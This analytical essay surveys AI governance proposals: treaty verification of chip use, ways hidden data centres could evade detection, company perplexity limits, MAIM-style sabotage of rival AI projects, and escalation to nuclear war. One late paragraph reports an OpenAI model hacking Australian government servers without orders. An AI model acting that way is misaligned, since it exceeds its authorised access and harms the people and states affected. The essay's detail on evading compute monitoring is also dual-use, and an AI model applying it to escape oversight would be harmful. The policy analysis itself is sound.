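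Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the facilities, they would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some calculations to check that the owner had reported them honestly. Slow cables between the chips would also make training harder, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

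These rules leave two large gaps. One is that the draft limits training but lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025, it was not obvious that these models could do much towards building superintelligence. METR's evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came only 14 months later. A treaty signed now would have to include checks on what people ask their models to do, which Scher and colleagues admit would be far more intrusive.

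The other gap is that a thief could run a stolen trillion-parameter model on a cluster small enough to be legal and unmonitored, though not for many users at once. Such a model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or less if compressed further, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

### Inspecting buildings and researchers

If one country suspected another of hiding chips, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could block one of its own sites. The Baruch Plan would have abolished vetoes over punishment, but the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, presumably because neither government would sign without it, and rely on each country's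 spies to make up for this weakness.

The treaty would also ban some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad.

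A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce because many people could do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are critical, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Since an AI can now do part of a researcher's job, watching only the top few thousand people may soon miss much of the research.

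### States that refuse

Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could use force only as a last resort, and would have to explain publicly what would make them stop and avoid harming civilians where practical. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

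A country that never signed would not have made that promise. The draft cites Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents, but neither targeted a nuclear power. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea are nuclear powers, and any of them might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could persuade nearly everyone, which is plausible, since together they would control most of the chips. Even so, the treaty ultimately depends on the same conventional means as Herd's plan, though with more countries behind them and fewer projects to attack.

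A country could legally leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters. If it kept 100,000 H100s instead, it could finish a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit, in about four months. The remaining members would have to decide very quickly whether to attack.

### Finding a secret data centre

An ordinary large data centre is likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are increasingly hard to tell from other buildings. Sales records help, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the company that owns them. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

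A country could also hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with 100,000 H100s might be impossible to detect once it was running. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the ships that laid its cables or brought repair crews, and large training runs currently need a lot of repairs. The site would use about 130 megawatts, based on the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state with a nuclear navy might not need the public grid.

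A less exotic method is to divide the training among many small sites, each of which trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective, though records of who has held each chip and reports from insiders would still help.

Even small sites running AI chips use electricity around the clock. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households. That practically rules out hiding them in private homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a steady load stands out in a commercial building too. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six had such a flat pattern. Electricity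 companies already do this kind of monitoring. One in British Columbia used its meters to find illegal cannabis farms of about the same size, and cut power theft by more than 80%.

Chips are harder to find when they share a large factory's power supply. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice if they used up to a fifth of the factory's power. On that assumption, about fifty industrial sites in the United States could each hide 20,000 H100s, enough to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. Inspectors could visit all fifty. Smaller clusters could be hidden in many more places, but a project that used them would need more sites where it could be discovered. If a project used 100 sites, inspectors who searched a random 3% of the possible hosts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

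In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of inspections is similar to the roughly 30,000 that American workplace safety inspectors carry out each year. This is affordable, but under the draft treaty foreigners could demand only 20. The rest would be up to the country's own officials, who may be the people hiding the chips. He also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

### What better algorithms do to the watch

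All these methods work best when a dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that trend continues and the time allowed for training stays the same, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 400 after five. Soon after the second year, the project would be too small for satellites to detect. After eight years it would need only 16 chips and would no longer have to declare them.

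With 400 chips, a project could use 25 sites of 16 chips each. Inspectors would then have to search 11% of the possible hosts, rather than 3%, for the same 95% chance of finding at least one site. Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. If both trends continued for five years, a run that now needs 130 megawatts would need about 50 kilowatts, roughly what 40 households use.

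The draft treaty bans research on algorithms and chips for this reason. Even a partly effective ban would be useful. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under such a treaty. At that rate, the number of chips the project needs would take more than 13 years to fall from 100,000 to 400, and would still be about 13,000 after five years. A sudden discovery could make it fall faster. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

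A project that stopped its rivals by sabotage would have no treaty against research, and its attack might push the survivors to look for methods that need fewer chips. At first it could watch a few hundred large buildings, but within a few years it would have to watch ordinary offices and eventually homes.

### Surveillance by AI

An early AGI could do much of this monitoring cheaply. It could read every electricity meter, compare satellite images, follow shipping records and listen to conversations. It could also protect privacy better than human analysts if it reported only clear violations and deleted everything else. But the United States and China would hardly trust each other's AI to do this.

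False accusations would be common even if the AI were very accurate. Suppose it monitors ten million people who know something about AI, ten of whom are breaking the rules, and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse about 10,000 innocent people to catch the ten. If it monitored only the 5,000 leading researchers, it would wrongly accuse about five.

Meter readings reveal less than conversations, though they can show when a family is at home. Parshall sets privacy aside but notes that American law protects businesses less than homes. He can leave homes out of his method only because 16 chips use so much power. If two or three chips were enough, the safest policy against secret AI would be to inspect people's homes.

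Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the treaty's powers, but reply that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be much worse. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. It is less convincing as a defence of the same powers 30 years later, when the officials who hold them may have their own reasons not to declare AI safe. Keeping the research ban strict would help against both dangers, because research reduces the number of chips a dangerous AI needs, and the fewer it needs, the more people have to be monitored.

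### Limits that companies could agree on

The leading companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model predicts the next piece of text as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

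Perplexity falls if a new algorithm lets a company train a better predictor with the same chips, an improvement that the draft treaty's limit on computing would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

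Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for success.

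凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the model predicts text worse without becoming less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's remaining worry was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims its makers did not intend.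 Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress. It found that open-weight models with equal perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also applied to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would try harder at everything else. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

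Halving the pace would still be worthwhile, since safety researchers would have twice as long at each level of ability. But a company measures perplexity on its own computers, so outsiders would have to trust its reports or inspect it. The limit also wouldn't constrain Chinese developers unless they joined, and a hidden project wouldn't report its perplexity.

Kaplan would also track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what the companies fear, but it is hard to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely, so two companies could disagree in good faith about whether either had crossed the threshold.

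## Proposals to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project

Governments that can't agree on limits, or don't trust each other to keep them, could threaten to wreck each other's AI projects instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data.

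Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps soon have weapons that make nuclear deterrence useless. Other states will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds, and if every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

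In their view MAIM already exists, whether or not governments have noticed, because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage. Their example of a ladder of escalation has five rungs:

1. Spying on a rival's AI developers, their devices and their buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre or its power plant.
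4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, with attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the less escalatory options and consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. At most companies, they write, a spy needs only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office chat program, to get in. Training runs are also unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a company whose new model disappoints may never learn whether sabotage was the cause.

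Much of their other advice aims to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack on a data centre. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and let rivals inspect them, so that an attacker can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI inspectors might one day carry out these inspections without revealing company secrets. Terrorists and reckless governments should not get large numbers of chips, because threats may not restrain them.

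Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will hold until states have inspections they can trust.

### How MAIM differs from a pivotal act

A successful pivotal act would leave one actor able to stop everyone else, whereas under MAIM every major power could stop any other, including the strongest. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of one project winning a monopoly on advanced AI. They describe an American "Manhattan Project" in a desert compound, which satellites could easily spot, and doubt that China would wait quietly for it to succeed. A government planning a pivotal act would be running the sort of project that other governments are meant to sabotage under MAIM.

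A country that is behind also has fewer projects to stop, because it only has to stop those ahead of it. China would need to disable three American companies, whereas the United States, as the leader carrying out a pivotal act, would have to stop everyone behind it, including dozens of Chinese developers. Even a short delay might be worth having for China if it used the time to catch up or negotiate.

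MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes first, before the rival's AI is dangerous. A nuclear power deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that MAIM would lack features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a way to tell who attacked.

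Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, but say the critics are holding it to the wrong standard. They argue that a government can fear losing its project without knowing who would attack it, and compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

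That comparison is less convincing now than when it was made, three months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran. By American estimates, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only about six months, and they did not prevent another war the following February. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) restates the argument for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions. This helps because an argument can be doubtful even if each of its claims is plausible. If three independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51%.

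### Whether anyone could get far enough ahead

MAIM makes sense only if a rival's AI could threaten a country's survival. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI development.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could become decisive once AI does AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a company running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Progress may speed up much less than that because research has other bottlenecks, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If the United States still had a seven-month lead at that pace, it would be ahead by almost six years of progress at the old rate.

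The objection is much stronger in a slow takeoff. If the rate of progress only doubles, the same lead is worth 14 months of progress at the old rate. That might be a serious military advantage, but a government seems unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over it.

Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, doubted that governments would have the foresight to act at all. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI as American ones. This is convincing for the least aggressive measures. Agencies can spy on an AI company without asking their president to believe in superintelligence, but bombing one would probably require that belief.

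### When to strike

Several critics complained that MAIM has no clear red line that would trigger an attack. Gradual progress makes this worse, because if each model is only somewhat better than the last, no particular model is an obvious reason to attack, and a government that waits for a better reason may wait too long.

Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line. They write that other states would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AIs that is designing the next generation of AI entirely on its own. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they think deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence what people do, even though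 they often use imprecise words such as "reasonable".

If someone blacks out half the country's power grid, everyone knows it has happened, even if nobody knew beforehand how the United States would respond. The approach of recursive self-improvement may produce no such event. If people do 20% of the research at an AI company and their share halves every six months, it falls to 2.5% after 18 months, and at no point does the work suddenly become autonomous. The company can also keep a few people to sign off on the work.

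Waiting until a company reaches full autonomy, the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues set, might be too late. If AI could do 90% of the work almost instantly while people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would already go ten times as fast, which is the speed-up that worries them.

Abecassis raised the opposite problem, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. If it does turn out to be too fast, they say, inspections could help states agree on an earlier line with more room for error.

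An earlier line would give governments more time, but would also cover more projects that are harmless. For example, a limit on how much of its research a company may automate would affect every leading AI company, because AI already writes most of their code. Governments might still accept such a limit in a treaty, but they would find it much harder to justify bombing a foreign company for breaking a limit its own government had never accepted.

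If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would, as a last resort, use an attack low on the escalation ladder to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival could misread the signal, since a country that finds foreign code in its data centres may not assume that the sender wants to talk.

### What a rival can see

Even a perfect red line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that states can't observe each other's AI progress well and that a sudden improvement might catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worried that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early.

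Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM improves matters because it encourages states to exchange information and agree on inspections. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

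MAIM did not create the problem, but an open threat to attack certain projects gives countries another reason to hide them, as Iran's secrecy about its uranium suggests. A government that admitted to running an automated AI laboratory would be telling its rivals what to attack, unless it trusted them to accept some limit short of closing it.

METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how hard this kind of intelligence work would be. Even with the company's cooperation, METR's estimates of how much progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A foreign government would have little reason to worry about a speedup of 1.1 times, but it might take 2.9 as a sign that the recursion had begun. A spy agency would have to choose between such estimates with less access than METR had, while people in the company tried to mislead it.

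False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to build dangerous AGI, and the attacker's intelligence agency raises the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. Only about 32% of alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three.

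Covert sabotage also makes it harder for the target to tell why a training run failed. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that training runs fail for many innocent reasons, because this hides the saboteur. But the same ambiguity can make an ordinary failure look like sabotage. If each country knows the other has prepared such attacks, a bad batch of chips or a bug in new software may start a dispute that neither side can settle from the evidence.

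### Hundreds of sites

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also pointed out that an attacker might have to hit hundreds of sites. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address that number directly, but they stress that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. If they are right, an attacker could concentrate on a few big sites and a few suppliers.

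The number of sites that matter depends on how widely the target spreads its chips. By Epoch AI's count, China has about 1.12 million advanced AI chips. They would fill 11 data centres at 100,000 chips per site, 112 at 10,000, or 1,120 at 1,000. A 10,000-chip site is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and many 1,000-chip sites would look like any other building.

Training a leading model currently requires many chips close together, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. But copies of a finished model can run in separate places. A country that had already trained a model that was good at AI research could run thousands of copies at small sites and combine their results, though it would still need large clusters to test their ideas and train the next model. An attack on the largest data centres would therefore be more likely to slow recursive AI improvement than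 to stop it. Blocking new chips would not affect those already installed.

The number of sites also affects how high an attack would be on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues put an attack on a single data centre on the fourth rung, but a large attack on many of them on the fifth, with the wider hostilities. If stopping China's project required strikes on a hundred sites, a limited physical attack would not stop it, and the attacker would have to choose between sabotage that might not be enough and something very close to general war.

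### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Another objection is that sabotage does too little harm to deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up to avoid an attack or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going and hope the project survives. Abecassis made a similar point about determined rivals, who can rebuild.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm, the government should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If the attacker would also do 50 worth of damage to something else, a 60% chance is enough to deter the government. The attacker can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening other things the government values, such as its ports or power stations, but this escalates the dispute.

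The calculation leaves out that governments race partly because they fear losing, and MAIM could reduce that fear. If China is confident that it can disable an American project, it has less need to build superintelligence first, and the same goes for the United States. Winning is then worth less than 100 to both, so a weaker threat may be enough to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, might push the rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. And if it carried on despite repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

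All of this would probably slow the rival down. But it is much less than the word "deterrence" suggests, since the last benefit is a better justification for a larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves don't believe a state would race at any cost once it expected such a response.

How quickly the target can recover also matters. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf restarted their work elsewhere while Amazon's buildings there were still out of use, and an AI company with a copy of its model abroad might do the same if it could find enough chips. A government that expected its AI project to resume within weeks would not be very frightened by the threat.

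### Keeping data centres vulnerable

MAIM depends on every country being unable to protect its AI projects. During the Cold War, the superpowers worried that if one of them could shoot down missiles, it might feel safe enough to attack, so in 1972 they agreed to limit such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to reach similar understandings not to fortify large data centres. They also think fortification would be impractical, because building underground would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars, and not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

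The United Arab Emirates has an ordinary reason to consider underground data centres, since Iran has already attacked some data centres in the UAE. But a rival who took MAIM seriously could see a buried data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance. Any country within reach of a hostile neighbour's drones would have to choose between leaving its data centres exposed and alarming countries much further away.

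The same difficulty is worse in software. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends better security at AI companies so that terrorists can't steal dangerous models, yet relies on the Chinese and American governments being able to break into the same companies. A company could in theory stop criminals but not states, but in practice fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker. Each flaw that defenders repaired with the help of Mythos, for example, also left governments one less way to sabotage another country's AI.

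If AI eventually makes software very hard to break into, states would lose cyberattacks as a milder option and have only physical attacks left. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that defending against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind. That was a reasonable view in 2025, when people did most of this work, but AI is making much of it faster and easier.

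### The Stokes report

In late August 2026, the idea of attacking data centres reached a wider public through Jacob Stokes. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and now works on Indo-Pacific security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. News outlets soon said that he wanted to bomb China.

The summary of his report is much milder. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines what would happen between the United States and China if AGI arrived, without predicting when or whether it will. One of its nine recommendations is for American policymakers to conduct "a scenario exercise to test when and how" the country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The summary mentions no strikes. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, a better way to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology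 if China gets it first.

According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), Stokes wrote in the full report that the US government should consider extreme measures if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI or gave it AGI first. These included military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished it. Officials would first have to work out which sites to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

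*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but Stokes also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

The proposal, as reported, is to prepare for strikes and think about them in advance. Headlines left most of this out. Collins (2026) made it an instruction in the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("insane proposal", 2026) said that Stokes was proposing targeted strikes.

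William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, also objected to the careful version. He told reporters that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. An article on the Chinese-language site 华侨网 repeated his criticism. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing such strikes in public would poison the atmosphere. 看看新闻, a Shanghai news service, published the reaction of a local AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to American desperation. The American and Chinese presidents were due to discuss AI in Washington later that month.

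In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But he wanted force to back an international ban that would also have applied to the United States. In Stokes's scenario, the United States would stop China from reaching AGI while remaining free to build its own. That scenario is closer to a weak pivotal act than to MAIM, which would give China an equal right to attack American data centres. China would currently have more reason to attack than the United States would, because the American projects are ahead.

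Other parts of CNAS's summary weaken the case for a strike. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment, or one that outsiders can observe. Officials could then be planning a strike without knowing whether China already had AGI.

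Stokes also considers theft, which has advantages over bombing. A successful theft would end a Chinese monopoly without destroying anything, and might go unnoticed. Stokes notes that American intelligence agencies have not in decades organised themselves to steal technology, so they would need practice. But theft gives AGI to one more owner, so it doesn't help if the main danger is that too many people will have it.

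### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect other governments to eventually accept this view, as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

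The problem with Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is that each side can use it against the other. American companies already talk about recursion as a way to gain a lasting lead, so a Chinese official could cite the argument to justify sabotaging them today. An American official would call the same act an unprovoked attack on a private business.

Mazarr's alternative is a policy of restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint means not trying to use AI to dominate other great powers. Assurance means giving them good reason to believe this, and resilience means being able to withstand what a rival's AI might do. A resilient country can tolerate being behind for a while, so it has less reason to attack a rival that pulls ahead. A country following this policy might secure its power grid and military networks, protect its nuclear forces from new ways of finding them, and let foreign inspectors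 confirm that its largest data centres are not running an automated race to superintelligence.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also look for a stable way through the transition to AGI. The word "rideout" recalls nuclear strategy, where a country doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first alarm if they can survive a surprise attack.

Assurance is probably the weakest part of Mazarr's policy. Hendrycks and Khoja think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and they are probably right. Even if the American president meant it, the next one might not honor it. Both sides want inspections, which would make the promise more believable, but they disagree about whether governments would accept them without a threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they would. The sanctions and sabotage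 that preceded the 2015 agreement with Iran give this view some support, but the United States was also offering Iran something it wanted.

Resilience looks better the slower the takeoff is. In a slow takeoff, a country seven months behind can copy the leader's methods, use its own AI to fix its weaknesses and still have a nuclear deterrent. If the leader's AI improves so fast that a seven-month lead becomes the equivalent of six years, better-defended power grids may not help much. A government can't be sure in advance which of these it faces. It can start securing its networks anyway, but it would need to be much more certain before bombing a rival.

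## Models and crisis exercises on the path from sabotage to nuclear war

No nuclear power is known to have wrecked another's AI project, so there is no record of how the victim would respond. Researchers rely instead on theories of why states fight, game-theory models, and exercises in which experts act out a crisis. These are weaker evidence than the history of Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as a nuclear power could.

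### How a limited attack could escalate

The most obvious route is retaliation in kind. Suppose the United States destroyed 100,000 AI chips in a Chinese data centre, about 9% of the 1.12 million or so that China has by Epoch AI's count. If American companies had 12 million, China could destroy the same number in return, or the same share, which would be more than a million. Chinese officials might think matching the share was fair, while American officials would see an attack ten times as large as their own. Retaliation may also spread to other kinds of target. Iran described its July missile attack on an Amazon data centre as a response to an American strike on a nuclear power station.

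A victim could also mistake hacking for an attack on its nuclear forces. The difficulty of telling spying from sabotage matters most in the systems that detect missiles and transmit launch orders. The 2018 US nuclear policy review listed attacks on those systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons, and Russia published a similar condition in 2020. A saboteur who wanted only to damage an AI company and took care to avoid military networks could still cause alarm, because military and civilian networks share suppliers and software. Stuxnet, for example, was meant for one plant but spread to around 100,000 computers.

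Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms even when no enemy had tampered with them. In November 1979, American command posts saw signs of a massive Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. They would have had less reason to trust those checks if they had found foreign code in the network the week before.

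The intruder might even be an AI model acting without orders. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Cory Alpert recalls that during President Xi's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the servers had belonged to the Chinese military, China would have found it very hard to believe an American explanation that the model had acted by itself, even though it was true.

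Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. Several governments have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. These states are also the most likely targets of a pivotal act. A government that didn't know a rival had disabled its forces might enter a confrontation thinking it could win, instead of backing down.

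The third route is a country's fear of losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with this ability can tolerate a stronger rival. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. A government that expected this within a year or two might threaten nuclear war now, while it could still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of this kind could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

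Sabotage would make the fear much worse. China can respond to American progress by using its own AI to hide and protect its missiles. If an American attack disabled Chinese AI and left American AI running, China would lose that option, and its leaders would have to guess what the United States planned to do next. They would be more frightened the better the attack worked, since a failed attack would leave China angry but still able to compete.

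The attacker might also be the first to consider nuclear weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM, argues that MAIM's threat is not credible because neither country could strike on the necessary scale without nuclear weapons. An attacker whose conventional strikes had missed half the sites would have to either use more powerful weapons or stop and face an enraged rival that still had a working AI project.

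None of these routes leads automatically to nuclear war. The great powers have hacked one another for decades without a nuclear exchange. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's territory with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to stop. But neither country thought the other was about to become permanently dominant.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

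The political scientist James Fearon doubts that nuclear deterrence is in such danger. His paper "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution" appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House commissioned with RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon expects states to protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite his point that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

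The defender has the advantage when an attacker must destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 200 mobile missile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is about one in 28,000. Raising the chance per launcher to 99% increases the chance of destroying them all to only 13%, and the attacker needs 99.9% per launcher to get above 80%. A single surviving launcher may be enough to destroy a city, so even an attacker with a nearly perfect method would be taking an enormous risk.

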